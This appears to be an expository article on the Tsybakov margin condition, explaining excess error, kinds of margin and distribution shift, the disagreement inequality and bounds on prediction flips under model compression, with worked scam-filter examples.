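# The Tsybakov margin condition and accuracy under distribution shift

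## Classifiers, decision boundaries and kinds of distribution shift

The Tsybakov margin condition, or low-noise condition, is an assumption in statistical learning theory, named after the statistician Alexandre Tsybakov. It limits the probability of drawing an input whose two possible labels are almost equally likely. Statisticians use it mainly to prove that classifiers can learn quickly from data. Some arguments about robustness, meaning whether predictions stay the same under small changes, use a similar assumption about a trained model's output. Both assumptions are relevant to distribution shift, where a classifier is applied to data unlike its training data.

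### Label probability, the Bayes classifier and excess error

Binary classification means giving each input one of two labels. For example, a phone network might screen text messages for scams. The input x is the text of a message, and the label is 1 for a scam and 0 for anything else. A classifier h is any rule that assigns each text a 0 or a 1. Its error is the probability that it mislabels a new message, and its accuracy is one minus its error.

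The text of a message rarely determines its label with certainty. For example, a courier and a thief may send identical notices about an undelivered parcel, with a number to call. The label probability η(x) is the probability that the label is 1 given the input x. Suppose that η(x) is either 0.05 or 0.95 for 80% of messages, and that the other 20% are parcel notices with η(x) = 0.6.

The Bayes classifier h* predicts 1 exactly when η(x) is at least 1/2, so it flags every parcel notice. It errs on 5% of the clear messages and 40% of the parcel notices, so its overall error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 12%. No rule that uses only the text can have a lower error. *Harnessing the Power of Vicinity-Informed Analysis for Classification under Covariate Shift* (2024) treats the set of inputs with η(x) = 1/2 as the correct decision boundary. On that boundary the two labels are equally likely, so predicting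 either one gives the same error.

Any other classifier has some excess error, its error minus the Bayes classifier's error on the same distribution. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast Learning Rates for Plug-in Classifiers*, write it as an average over inputs:

excess error of h = E[ |2η(X) − 1| · 1{h(X) ≠ h*(X)} ]

Here E is the average over a random input X, and the factor 1{…} equals 1 where h disagrees with the Bayes classifier and 0 elsewhere. To derive the formula, note that at an input x, predicting 1 is wrong with probability 1 − η(x) and predicting 0 is wrong with probability η(x). Choosing the worse label therefore makes the chance of error at x higher by |2η(x) − 1| than choosing the better one.

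The weight |2η(x) − 1| is why a mistake near η = 1/2 costs little. A filter that passes all parcel notices disagrees with the Bayes classifier on a fifth of its traffic, yet its excess error is only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percentage points, because passing such a notice is wrong 60% of the time and flagging it is wrong 40% of the time. The same disagreement on messages with η(x) = 0.95 would cost 0.2 × 0.9 = 18 points. ("Mistake" in this sense means disagreement with the Bayes classifier. Passing a parcel notice that really came from a courier is a correct answer from the worse rule.)

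### Three quantities with the name "margin"

Most classifiers in use compute a score f(x), a real number whose sign gives the predicted label. That produces three different ways for an input to be close to the boundary:

- The noise margin |η(x) − 1/2| measures how far the label itself is from a coin toss. It is a property of the world and not of any model.
- The score margin |f(x)| measures how far the model's output is from changing sign.
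- The distance margin is the distance from x to the decision boundary, in whatever units measure changes to an input.

A parcel notice can have a small margin of one kind and a large margin of another. Its noise margin is 0.1, so small that nobody could label the message confidently. A model might still confidently classify it as "not a scam", with a score of −6 when most scores lie between −7 and 7, which is a large score margin. Adding a web link might raise the score to +2 and change the prediction, in which case the distance margin is a single edit.

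Authors seldom distinguish between kinds of margin. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) criticizes the literature for using "margin" interchangeably for gaps between outputs, distances in input space and distances inside a network's hidden layers. The score margin itself has two versions. Networks with many classes compute one number per class, called a logit. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) use the gap between the logits of the predicted class and the runner-up, which is never negative. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) measures the gap from the true class instead, so the margin is negative when the model is wrong. With two classes, |f(x)| corresponds to the gap that Ngnawé and colleagues use, which measures how firm a prediction is but not whether it is right.

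A large score guarantees some distance from the model's own boundary if the score never changes by more than L for each unit of change in the input (f is then called L-Lipschitz), because |f(x)| is then at most L times the distance from x to that boundary. The guarantee is weak when L is large. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (2016) likewise notes that, in deep networks, a large score does not necessarily imply a large distance from the boundary. A small score does not imply a small distance either, since a model can assign a score of 0.01 to a whole region of texts and change sign only far away.

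The Lipschitz bound does not guarantee that scores rank inputs in the same order as their distances from the boundary, as Ngnawé and colleagues observe. With L = 1, for example, an input at distance 1 may have a score of 0.9 while one at distance 2 has a score of 0.1. In practice the rankings by score and distance often agree fairly well, at least for models trained to resist small malicious changes to their inputs. Ngnawé and colleagues estimated distances for 10,000 test images by searching for the smallest change that altered each prediction, because the exact distance is intractable to compute for deep networks. They found correlations between score and distance of up to 0.86, though the link was clearly weaker for two of the models they examined on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

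The noise margin need not match either an input's distance from the Bayes boundary or the size of a model's score. An input right beside the boundary can have a large noise margin if η is steep there, and a distant input can have a small one if η is nearly flat. A model that has learned little about some kind of message may also give it a score near zero although its label is almost certain. For this reason, *Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026), a paper on ensembles of decision trees, warns that having little probability mass near the Bayes boundary does not by itself limit the mass at small scores, which requires a separate assumption.

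Tsybakov's condition concerns the noise margin and requires that P(|η(X) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ C·t^α. *Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift* (2025) describes the condition as controlling the mass around the decision boundary, where "around" means that η is close to 1/2, not that a few edits would move the input across the boundary. Robustness arguments often use the score margin or the distance margin instead, so conclusions that look similar can rest on assumptions about different quantities.

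### How source and target can differ

A classifier is trained or tested on a source distribution P and has to work on a target distribution Q. The two can differ in three ways.

A distribution shift can alter the inputs without changing their labels. For example, scammers misspell words, and rain and dusk alter camera images. In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) model this case by replacing each pair (x, y) with (x̃, y), where x̃ is the altered input.

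In covariate shift, the frequencies of inputs change while η stays the same. For example, parcel notices become more common in December, but a given notice is as likely to be a scam as before. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, write that this assumption seems restrictive at first but is well suited to images, speech and documents. Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, give the medical example of a diagnostic rule that is learned from patients in clinical studies and then has to classify the general public.

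Finally, η itself may change from η_P to η_Q, which is called posterior drift. For example, if a fraud ring starts sending fake parcel notices, the same text becomes more likely to be fraudulent. Cai and Wei give other examples. Crowd workers and experts label the same pictures with different reliability, new treatments change how common a disease is in a given group, and storage or transmission errors corrupt some labels more than others. Their definition keeps the input frequencies fixed, which isolates the effect of the labels.

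Altering inputs usually changes η, which covariate shift leaves fixed. The two are easy to confuse, partly because Kumar and colleagues call their own setting a covariate shift. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 messages contain a link and 300 of those are scams, while 50 of the 500 messages without a link are scams. Scammers then delete the links from 200 of their messages, and nothing else changes. Every message keeps the same label, but the share of scams falls from 60% to 33% among messages with a link and rises from 10% to 36% among those without one. If the presence of a link is the filter's only input, the Bayes classifier flagged messages with links before the change and flags nothing after it.

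Real shifts mix these changes. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts employment from census data. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. The paper's method divides such a drop between changed input frequencies and a changed relation between inputs and labels. The relation can only be compared on inputs that occur in both places, so the method constructs a shared distribution, with most of its mass on those inputs, and measures the effect of the changed relation there. Reweighting the old data may be enough to correct for changed frequencies, but a changed relation may call for new labels from Maryland.

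### Distances between distributions

A guarantee about shift needs a measure of how far Q is from P, and the usual measures suit different kinds of change.

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event. It ranges from 0 to 1. If parcel notices go from 20% to 50% of traffic and nothing else changes, the total variation is 0.3. Total variation does not depend on how similar two inputs are, and as Kumar and colleagues point out, it is 1 whenever the two distributions share no inputs. For example, it would be 1 if a network began adding a new invisible character to every text.

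The density ratio dQ/dP measures how common an input is under the target relative to the source. For the parcel notices it is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and for the other messages it is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. An upper limit on the ratio rules out inputs that are common in the target but almost absent from the source. Kpotufe and Martinet give an example in which the ratio grows without bound near 0, because the target is uniform on the interval from −1 to 1 while the source density shrinks to zero at the middle. They also show that source data can still help when the source is uniform over a cube and the target lies on a flat slice through it, even though no density ratio exists in that case.

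A coupling pairs draws from P with draws from Q so that the first members of the pairs follow P and the second members follow Q. Two distributions have many couplings, and the natural one for altered messages pairs each original with its edited version. This coupling is label-preserving, meaning that both members of each pair have the same label. Kumar and colleagues and *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) both enforce label preservation by setting the distance between examples with different labels to infinity. A label-preserving coupling exists only if scams make up the same share of both distributions.

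The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart paired inputs are under the coupling that makes this distance smallest. The average version, W₁, uses the mean distance within pairs. The worst-case version, W∞, uses the largest distance, ignoring pairs of total probability zero. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) informally describes a target as within ε in this sense if one can produce it by moving points by at most ε. Suppose that ten messages in 1,000 change by 50 characters each and the rest stay the same. Pairing each message with its own later version gives a mean distance of 0.5 characters and a maximum of 50.

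The worst-case distance is never smaller than the average distance, so limiting how far every input can move is a stronger assumption than limiting the average. *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* (2023) states this ordering for the whole family of Wasserstein distances. Research on adversarial attacks traditionally assumes a limit on every input, while Kumar and colleagues argue for a limit on the average because weather does not alter every photograph by the same amount.

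### The two parts of a change in accuracy

Rearranging the definition of excess error gives an identity that holds for every classifier on every distribution:

accuracy = Bayes accuracy − excess error

Bayes accuracy is the accuracy of the Bayes classifier, and it equals 1/2 + E|η(X) − 1/2|, where the second term is the average noise margin. When the distribution shifts from P to Q, a fixed classifier's accuracy can change because the Bayes accuracy changes or because the classifier's shortfall from it changes. These two quantities can change differently, as they can for the filter that passes all parcel notices and otherwise agrees with the Bayes classifier.

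| Distribution | Bayes accuracy | Excess error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source: 20% parcel notices, η_P = 0.6 | 88% | 4 points | 84% |
| Covariate shift: 50% parcel notices, η unchanged | 77.5% | 10 points | 67.5% |
| Posterior drift: 20% parcel notices, η_Q = 0.4 | 88% | 0 points | 88% |
| Posterior drift: 20% parcel notices, η_Q = 0.9 | 94% | 16 points | 78% |

Under the covariate shift, the filter loses 16.5 points. Of these, 10.5 come from the fall in Bayes accuracy, and no replacement filter could recover them from the text alone. In the last row, the filter does worse even though the task has become easier. Measuring accuracy alone does not distinguish these cases. Neither does dividing the loss by cause, as Cai and colleagues propose, because a change in input frequencies can affect both Bayes accuracy and the filter's shortfall from it.

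Boundary mass is the probability that a stated margin is at most t. In the example above, the noise margin is at most 0.1 for 20% of messages in the source and 50% after the covariate shift. The noise margin appears in the formula for Bayes accuracy and, doubled, as the weight in the formula for excess error, so a limit on boundary mass could affect either quantity or both. The questions for each kind of shift are therefore which part of the change in accuracy the limit controls and whether the limit must hold on the source, the target or both.

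## What the Tsybakov condition says

A distribution satisfies the Tsybakov margin condition with margin exponent α and constant C if

P(0 < |η(X) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ C·t^α for every t > 0.

The left side is the boundary mass for the noise margin, excluding inputs where η(x) is exactly 1/2. The exponent α determines how quickly this mass must vanish as t shrinks. Halving t halves the bound if α = 1 and divides it by four if α = 2. Only small values of t matter for the exponent. Pentacaput (2018) notes in *Optimal exponential bounds on the accuracy of classification* that a bound for t up to some t₀ implies a bound for all t with a larger C.

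The constant matters as much as the exponent when t is not tiny, and the exponent alone reveals little about the boundary mass at any particular t. In the scam filter example, the noise margin is 0.1 for the 20% of messages that are parcel notices and 0.45 for the rest. The messages as a whole satisfy the condition with α = 1 and C = 2.3, with α = 2 and C = 20, and with α = 3 and C = 200. They satisfy it for every α, as does any distribution with finitely many possible inputs, because there is a smallest nonzero noise margin. But with α = 3 and C = 200, the bound at t = 0.2 is 160%, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

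### The cases α = 0, α = 1 and α = ∞

The condition holds for every distribution when α = 0 and C = 1. Authors include this case so that one formula covers results with and without the margin assumption.

When α = 1, the boundary mass is at most proportional to t. This happens in one dimension if η passes through 1/2 at a steady slope and the inputs have a bounded density there.

By convention, α = ∞ means that P(0 < |η(X) − 1/2| ≤ t₀) = 0 for some t₀ > 0, so η(X) is either exactly 1/2 or more than t₀ away from it. This is Massart's condition, and the scam filter's messages satisfy it for any t₀ below 0.1. Yan's lecture notes, *Fast rate under margin condition*, start from the stricter case where η is always 0 or 1, so the input determines the label.

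The name "low-noise condition" can mislead, because the condition limits how often η(x) is close to 1/2, not the average amount of noise. If η(x) is 0.4 for half of all inputs and 0.6 for the other half, Massart's condition holds, yet the Bayes classifier is wrong 40% of the time. The condition could also fail for every positive α even if η(x) is 0 or 1 for 99% of inputs, provided its values on the other 1% are concentrated heavily enough near 1/2.

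### Why the condition leaves out exact ties

Suppose that 10% of messages consist of the single word "Hello", and that exactly half of these come from scammers. Without the "0 <" in the condition, the left side would be at least 0.1 however small t was, so no positive α would work. Audibert and Tsybakov exclude these messages because they cannot contribute to any classifier's excess error.

Many authors use the simpler bound on P(|η(X) − 1/2| ≤ t), which includes ties, where η(X) = 1/2. *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning* (Kpotufe, Yuan and Zhao, 2022) notes that the literature gives both versions the same name. The simpler version is stricter when α is positive, because letting t go to zero shows that ties must have probability zero. The Bayes classifier is then unique except on a set of inputs with probability zero.

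How a classifier breaks ties doesn't affect its error, but it can change how often its predictions differ from another classifier's. Two filters that differ only on "Hello" have the same error but disagree on a tenth of all traffic. A statement about how often predictions differ therefore needs either the stricter version of the condition or an explicit exception for ties.

### A family with every positive exponent

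Let X be uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, and for some k > 0 let

η(x) = 1/2 + sign(x)·|x|^k / 2.

The label probability rises from 0 at the left end to 1 at the right end and crosses 1/2 at x = 0. The noise margin is |x|^k/2, which is at most t exactly when |x| ≤ (2t)^(1/k). For t up to 1/2, this has probability (2t)^(1/k), so the condition holds with α = 1/k and C = 2^(1/k). No larger exponent works, because this probability equals the bound Ct^α.

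| k | Shape of η at the boundary | α | Mass at t = 0.05 | Mass at t = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | vertical tangent | 2 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 | straight line | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | flat | 1/3 | 46% | 22% |

As k approaches 0, η approaches a jump from 0 to 1 and α goes to infinity. As k grows, η approaches a plateau at 1/2 and α goes to 0. *Optimal Aggregation of Classifiers in Statistical Learning* (Tsybakov, 2004) describes the jump as the best situation for learning and the plateau as the worst.

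### Origins and rival notations

The condition first appeared in *Smooth Discrimination Analysis* (Mammen and Tsybakov, 1999), which considered a slightly different problem. Given one sample from a density f and one from a density g, the task was to decide which density had produced a new observation. The condition limits the size of the region where f and g are nearly equal. The set where |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ t must have measure (which can be ordinary volume) at most a constant times t^α.

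If the two classes are equally common, η = f/(f + g), and therefore

η − 1/2 = (f − g) / (2(f + g)).

When both densities are bounded, f − g is small wherever the noise margin is small, so the 1999 condition implies the later one on the region it covers. The converse can fail where data are rare. For example, if f = 0.009 and g = 0.001, the densities differ by only 0.008 even though η is 0.9.

Mammen and Tsybakov also give a rule for finding the exponent. If the first r derivatives of f − g vanish at the boundary and some derivative of order r + 1 does not, then α = 1/(r + 1) under some regularity conditions. The cubic in the table has two vanishing derivatives, which gives α = 1/3 again. They suggest that the case r = 0, where α = 1, may be the most interesting.

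In 2004 Tsybakov restated the idea in terms of η. His main assumption was an inequality, with exponent κ, relating excess error to disagreement with the Bayes classifier, and he derived it from the bound on boundary mass. The version at the start of this section, which excludes ties, comes from Audibert and Tsybakov (2007).

The literature has at least three ways of writing the exponent. *Beyond Tsybakov* (Mohri and Zhong, 2025) and Yan's notes bound the boundary mass by a constant times t^(a/(1−a)), with a between 0 and 1 (Mohri and Zhong also call this α). The conversions are a = α/(1 + α) and κ = (1 + α)/α, so κ = 1/a.

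| α here | a | κ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ∞ | no assumption |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 3 | η like a parabola's arm at the boundary |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | η with a steady slope |
| 2 | 2/3 | 3/2 | η with a vertical tangent |
| ∞ | 1 | 1 | Massart's condition |

The shapes assume inputs spread evenly along a line. "α = 1" can mean a steady slope in one paper and Massart's condition in another. Kpotufe and colleagues write β for the margin exponent and α for the smoothness of η. Some authors replace |η(x) − 1/2| with |2η(x) − 1|, the gap between the two label probabilities. This doubles the margin, which changes C by a factor of 2^α but does not change the exponent.

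### From small excess error to few disagreements

A classifier's excess error is at most the probability that it disagrees with the Bayes classifier, because disagreeing on an input raises the probability of error there by at most 1. A small excess error does not generally imply a small probability of disagreement. If η(x) = 0.5001 for every input, a classifier that always predicts 0 disagrees with the Bayes classifier everywhere but has an excess error of only 0.0002. The Tsybakov condition gives an upper bound on the probability of disagreement in terms of the excess error.

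Let ε be the excess error of a classifier h, and let D be the probability that h disagrees with the Bayes classifier h* at an input with η(x) ≠ 1/2. Choose any t > 0. By the condition, at most C·t^α of these disagreements can fall where the noise margin is t or less. The rest have probability at least D − C·t^α, and each of them costs more than 2t, because the cost of a disagreement is |2η(x) − 1|. Hence

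ε ≥ 2t·(D − C·t^α).

This holds for every t, so one may pick the t that makes the right side largest. A small t makes each disagreement look cheap, while a large t leaves too few disagreements to count. Setting the derivative to zero gives C·t^α = D/(1 + α), and substituting that value gives

ε ≥ (2α/(1 + α)) · D · (D/((1 + α)C))^(1/α).

The right side is a constant times D^((1+α)/α), which is where Tsybakov gets κ = (1 + α)/α. Solving for D yields the disagreement inequality:

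D ≤ K·ε^(α/(1+α)), where K = (1 + α) · C^(1/(1+α)) · (2α)^(−α/(1+α)).

For α = 1, the inequality becomes D ≤ √(2Cε). The argument is shorter under Massart's condition: each disagreement raises the probability of error on that input by at least 2t₀, so D ≤ ε/(2t₀). The filter that passes all parcel notices reaches this bound, with an excess error of 4 percentage points and disagreement on 20% of messages.

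The proof's bound is looser than necessary because it counts only 2t of excess error for each disagreement outside the boundary region, even when the disagreement adds more. Mohri and Zhong instead add up the contributions with an integral, which improves the α = 1 bound to √(Cε). In the straight-line case of the family above, C = 2 and the bound becomes √(2ε). A classifier that gives the wrong label on the interval from −s to s and the right one elsewhere has D = s and ε = s²/2, so D equals the improved bound. At an excess error of 1 percentage point, up to 14% of predictions can differ from the Bayes classifier's, and reducing the excess error by a factor of 100 reduces that share only by a factor of 10.

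The exponent α/(1 + α) cannot be improved either. A classifier that switches its prediction at x = s rather than at 0, for some s between 0 and 1, disagrees with the Bayes classifier with probability s/2 and has excess error ε = s^(k+1)/(2(k + 1)). The probability of disagreement is therefore proportional to ε^(1/(k+1)), which equals ε^(α/(1+α)) because α = 1/k. At an excess error of 1 percentage point, this classifier disagrees on 5% of inputs when k = 1/2, on 10% when k = 1 and on 27% when k = 3.

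If the disagreement inequality holds for every classifier, it implies the Tsybakov condition in turn. Pentacaput proves this by testing the inequality on the boundary region itself. Take a classifier that disagrees with the Bayes classifier exactly where 0 < |η(x) − 1/2| ≤ t. Then D is the boundary mass and ε is at most 2tD. Putting this into D ≤ K·ε^(α/(1+α)) and solving for D gives

D ≤ K^(1+α)·(2t)^α,

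which is the Tsybakov condition with a different constant.

The two forms are equivalent only if ties have probability zero or do not count as disagreements. Pentacaput excludes ties from the margin condition but states the result for all sets of inputs, so the result fails in the "Hello" example. Disagreeing on "Hello" adds no excess error, so the bound on the probability of disagreement is zero, but that probability is 0.1.

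### Why a smooth η limits the exponent

A large α makes the disagreement inequality stronger, but many distributions cannot satisfy the condition with a large α. If η is L-Lipschitz and takes values on both sides of 1/2 inside a region where the input density is at least some m > 0, then α is at most 1.

In one dimension, take a point where η is below 1/2 and a point to its right where η is above 1/2. Somewhere between them lies a last point b with η(b) = 1/2. Just to the right of b, η exceeds 1/2, and within a distance t/L of b it exceeds 1/2 by at most t. For small t, this stretch has probability at least m·t/L, and the condition then requires

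m·t/L ≤ C·t^α.

If α > 1, the right side shrinks faster than the left, and the inequality fails once t is small enough. The same argument works in higher dimensions. One can draw a bundle of parallel lines from a small ball where η < 1/2 to a small ball where η > 1/2. Each line contains such a stretch, so the total mass of these stretches is at least a constant times t.

Audibert and Tsybakov give a more general limit that also covers functions steeper than Lipschitz ones. If η changes by at most L·r^β over a distance r, for some β ≤ 1, and crosses 1/2 in the interior of the region where the inputs have positive density, then α is at most 1/β. For example, α can reach 2 when β = 1/2, as in the k = 1/2 row of the first table. Making η smoother than Lipschitz does not lower the limit below 1, but a smooth η that is flat at the boundary can still have a small α.

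To exceed 1, a distribution has to break one of these assumptions:

- The inputs can thin out. If η(x) = 1/2 + x/2 on the interval from −1 to 1 and the density is proportional to x², the boundary mass is (2t)³ and α = 3. In the extreme case there is a gap, which Audibert and Tsybakov describe as a corridor of zero probability between the two classes, and α can be infinite.
- η can be steeper than any Lipschitz function at the boundary, or jump across 1/2.
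- η can touch 1/2 without crossing it. Audibert and Tsybakov give the example η(x) = 1/2 − c‖x‖² for inputs uniform on a ball in d dimensions. Here the boundary mass is proportional to t^(d/2), so α = d/2, which is 5 in ten dimensions. But the Bayes classifier predicts 0 everywhere except at the centre, so there is hardly a boundary to speak of.

An argument that assumes α = 3 for an ordinary two-class problem is therefore also assuming something about where data are absent or how abruptly labels change. For photographs of cats and dogs a gap seems plausible to me neither as obviously true nor as obviously false, 

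and anyone who relies on one should give evidence for it.

### Variants of the condition

In active learning, the learner chooses which inputs to have labelled. Kpotufe and colleagues show that the achievable learning rate then depends on whether the margin condition counts ties in the boundary mass. Suppose η is smooth and the inputs are spread almost uniformly. If the condition includes ties, an active learner can improve on the usual rate. If it leaves them out, no active learner can improve on that rate by more than a constant factor. An active learner saves labels by abandoning regions where the answer is already clear. It should also abandon regions of exact ties, but it cannot effectively distinguish a tie from a very small margin, so it keeps requesting labels there. Their refined condition treats the probability of a tie as a separate number ε₀ and bounds the mass including ties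 by ε₀ plus a power of t.

The Tsybakov condition covers every input with a small noise margin, including those that all the classifiers under consideration label correctly. Mohri and Zhong's model margin noise condition covers only inputs where a given classifier h disagrees with the Bayes classifier. They define the model margin as the probability of the Bayes classifier's label minus the probability of h's label, so it is |2η(x) − 1| where the two disagree and 0 where they agree. Their condition bounds the probability that the model margin lies between 0 and t, for every h in a chosen set. The Tsybakov condition implies this condition, which is enough for the disagreement inequality to hold within that set.

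To show that the new condition is weaker, Mohri and Zhong take X uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and η(x) = 1/2 + c·x^β, with the Bayes classifier as the only member of the set. The model margin is then always 0, so the new condition holds trivially. The boundary mass is proportional to t^(1/β), so the Tsybakov condition fails for any exponent above 1/β. It still holds with exponent 1/β, so the example does not show that the condition fails for every exponent.

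The Tsybakov condition fails for every positive α if η(x) = 1/2 + e^(−1/x)/2 on the same interval, because the boundary mass is 1/ln(1/(2t)) for small t, which shrinks more slowly than any positive power of t. Classifiers that predict 1 whenever x ≤ 1/2 still satisfy a strong bound on this distribution. They can disagree with the Bayes classifier only where x > 1/2, and disagreement there adds at least e^(−2), or about 0.135, times its probability to the excess error. The probability of disagreement is therefore at most 7.4 times the excess error. This advantage of model margin noise depends on the chosen set of classifiers. If the set contains the rule that always predicts the opposite of the Bayes classifier, model margin noise is the same as the Tsybakov condition when there are no ties.

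**The Boltzmann margin.** Yang, Shafaei and Lan (2026), in *Near-Exponential Convergence Rates for kNN Classification based on Boltzmann Margin*, propose a condition between Tsybakov's and Massart's:

P(|η(X) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ A·exp(−γ·t^(−β)), with A, γ and β positive.

Here the mass near the boundary can be positive for every t > 0, but it vanishes faster than every power of t as t approaches 0, so the Tsybakov condition holds for every finite α. For α = β, one can take C = A/γ, because e^(−u) is at most 1/u. Yang and colleagues mistakenly print this constant as γ/A. At larger t, the new bound can be looser than a Tsybakov bound. With A = 1, γ = 0.1 and β = 1, the new bound allows a mass of 37% at t = 0.1 and 0.005% at t = 0.01, while a Tsybakov bound with α = 1 and C = 2 allows 20% and 2%.

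Yang and colleagues also assume that η is smooth in the sense of the previous subsection. If a smooth η crosses 1/2 where data are plentiful, α cannot exceed a finite limit. Their two assumptions together therefore require the inputs to become very rare wherever η crosses 1/2.

**Geometric noise.** Ingo Steinwart and Clint Scovel introduced a condition that combines the noise margin with the distance margin, in work on a family of classifiers called support vector machines. Write τ(x) for the distance from x to the decision boundary and d for the number of input dimensions. Geometric noise with exponent q requires

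E[ |2η(X) − 1| · exp(−τ(X)²/t) ] ≤ C·t^(qd/2) for every t > 0.

The exponential factor is close to 1 for inputs much nearer to the boundary than √t and close to 0 for inputs much farther away, so the left side is roughly the mass within √t of the boundary, weighted by the loss from a mistake there.

In the family with η(x) = 1/2 + sign(x)·|x|^k/2, the left side is at most a constant times t^((k+1)/2), so q = k + 1. A flatter η raises Steinwart and Scovel's geometric exponent q and lowers Tsybakov's exponent α, so neither can substitute for the other. For example, k = 3 gives q = 4 and α = 1/3, while k = 1/2 gives q = 1.5 and α = 2. Flatness lowers α because it puts more inputs at small noise margins, and it raises q because each mistake near the boundary adds less excess risk.

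**More than two labels.** With several labels, the margin is usually the gap between the two highest label probabilities. For two labels, this gap is |2η(x) − 1|, twice the noise margin. Kpotufe and colleagues distinguish it from a second gap, between the highest probability and the next strictly lower one. If a message is an advertisement with probability 0.4, a scam with probability 0.4 and a personal note with probability 0.2, the usual gap is 0 and the second gap is 0.2. The second gap extends Audibert and Tsybakov's treatment of ties. Choosing "advertisement" or "scam" gives the same expected error, while choosing "personal note" raises the chance of error by 0.2.

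## Why only inputs near the boundary change their predicted label

Compressing a model, retraining it or running it on different hardware can change its scores even when the inputs stay the same. Let f be the old score and g the new one, and suppose that they differ by at most ε on every input. If the prediction for x changes, zero lies between f(x) and g(x) or equals one of them. The distance from f(x) to zero is then at most the distance from f(x) to g(x), which is at most ε. Every input with |f(x)| > ε therefore keeps its predicted label, and

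flip rate ≤ P(|f(X)| ≤ ε) ≤ C·ε^α.

The second step assumes that P(|f(X)| ≤ t) ≤ C·t^α for every t > 0. This is the Tsybakov condition with f in place of η − 1/2, so C and α describe the model's scores, not the labels. The bound has to include inputs with f(x) = 0, because an arbitrarily small change can flip their predicted labels.

The argument is symmetric in f and g, so a margin bound on g works as well. For example, an engineer who has only the compressed version of a scam filter can count the messages it scores between −0.2 and 0.2. If these make up 3% of messages, and compression changed no score by more than 0.2, the original filter and the compressed one give the same label to at least 97% of messages.

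An input with a small score margin can flip, but whether it does depends on how the scores change. Let f(x) = x, with X uniform on the interval from −1 to 1. If no score changes by more than ε = 0.05, at most 5% of inputs can flip. Moving every score by 0.05 toward zero reaches this bound, because every score within 0.05 of zero changes sign. Adding 0.05 to every score flips only the inputs just below zero, which are 2.5% of the total. Doubling every score flips nothing, although it changes some scores by as much as 1.

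### Scores that are close only on average

Compression may change most scores slightly and a few by a lot, in which case no small ε covers every input. Suppose instead that the p-th-power mean difference is ε, meaning that

(E|f(X) − g(X)|^p)^(1/p) = ε.

This is the average difference for p = 1 and the root-mean-square difference for p = 2.

Choose any t > 0. A flip still requires |f(x)| ≤ |f(x) − g(x)|, so a flipped input either has a score margin of at most t or has a score that changed by more than t. The margin bound limits the probability of a small margin to C·t^α. Markov's inequality limits the probability of a large change to (ε/t)^p. Hence

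flip rate ≤ C·t^α + (ε/t)^p.

Raising t makes large changes rarer but admits more inputs near the boundary. Setting the derivative to zero gives t = (p·ε^p/(αC))^(1/(p+α)), and at this t the bound equals

(1 + α/p)·C·t^α, which is of order ε^(pα/(p+α)).

For α = 1, the exponent is 1/2 when p = 1 and 2/3 when p = 2, and it approaches 1 as p grows. With C = 2 and α = 1, the bound guarantees that at most 10% of predictions flip if the difference is at most 0.05 on every input, but at most 63% if the average difference is 0.05.

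No better exponent is possible without further assumptions, because the changes could be concentrated on the inputs nearest the boundary. If f(x) = x again, and g moves every score with |x| ≤ s just across zero and leaves the others alone, the average change is s²/2 and the flip rate is s. With s = 0.1, an average change of 0.005 flips 10% of predictions.

There is no obvious reason for rounding errors to be larger on inputs near the boundary. If the size of the change is independent of the score, a change of size δ flips an input with probability at most C·δ^α. Averaging over δ gives a flip rate of at most C·E|f − g|^α, which is at most C·ε^α whenever α ≤ p. This is the same bound that holds when f and g differ by at most ε on every input.

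### Flip rate, accuracy and excess error

With two labels, every flip either turns a correct prediction into a wrong one (a loss) or does the reverse (a gain). The flip rate is losses plus gains, and the change in accuracy is gains minus losses. Accuracy therefore changes by at most the flip rate, and does not change if gains equal losses. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026), a paper on compressed language models, uses this decomposition. If v of N answers flip and a share u of the flips are gains, the score changes by v(2u − 1)/N.

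*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) proposed reporting flips alongside accuracy for compressed models. A flip is an answer that changes from correct to incorrect or from incorrect to correct. On multiple-choice questions, the metric omits changes from one wrong answer to another, so it can be lower than the share of changed predictions.

Flips cost much less when f is the true noise, f = η − 1/2, and g comes from an estimate of η. Every flip is then a disagreement with the Bayes classifier and costs 2|η(x) − 1/2|, which is at most 2ε because only inputs with |f(x)| ≤ ε can flip. At most a share C·ε^α of inputs pay this cost, so

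excess error ≤ 2C·ε^(1+α).

Audibert and Tsybakov prove this bound together with the bound on the flip rate. Their flip rate excludes inputs where both labels are equally likely. When closeness holds only on average, they split the inputs at t in a similar way and obtain an excess error of order ε^(p(1+α)/(p+α)).

The table gives these bounds for a difference of 0.05. In the family above, C = 2 and α = 1 describe the label probability that crosses 1/2 in a straight line, and C = 4 and α = 2 describe the one that crosses with a vertical tangent.

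| C and α | Where g is within 0.05 of η − 1/2 | Flip rate at most | Excess error at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | on every input | 10% | 1% |
| 2 and 1 | in root mean square | 41% | 8.8% |
| 4 and 2 | on every input | 1% | 0.1% |
| 4 and 2 | in root mean square | 20% | 6.3% |

If the estimate flips the predicted label of every input it can, the flip rates in the two examples are exactly 10% and 1%. The excess errors are then 0.5% and 0.07%, somewhat below the bounds, because most of the flipped inputs have a noise margin smaller than 0.05.

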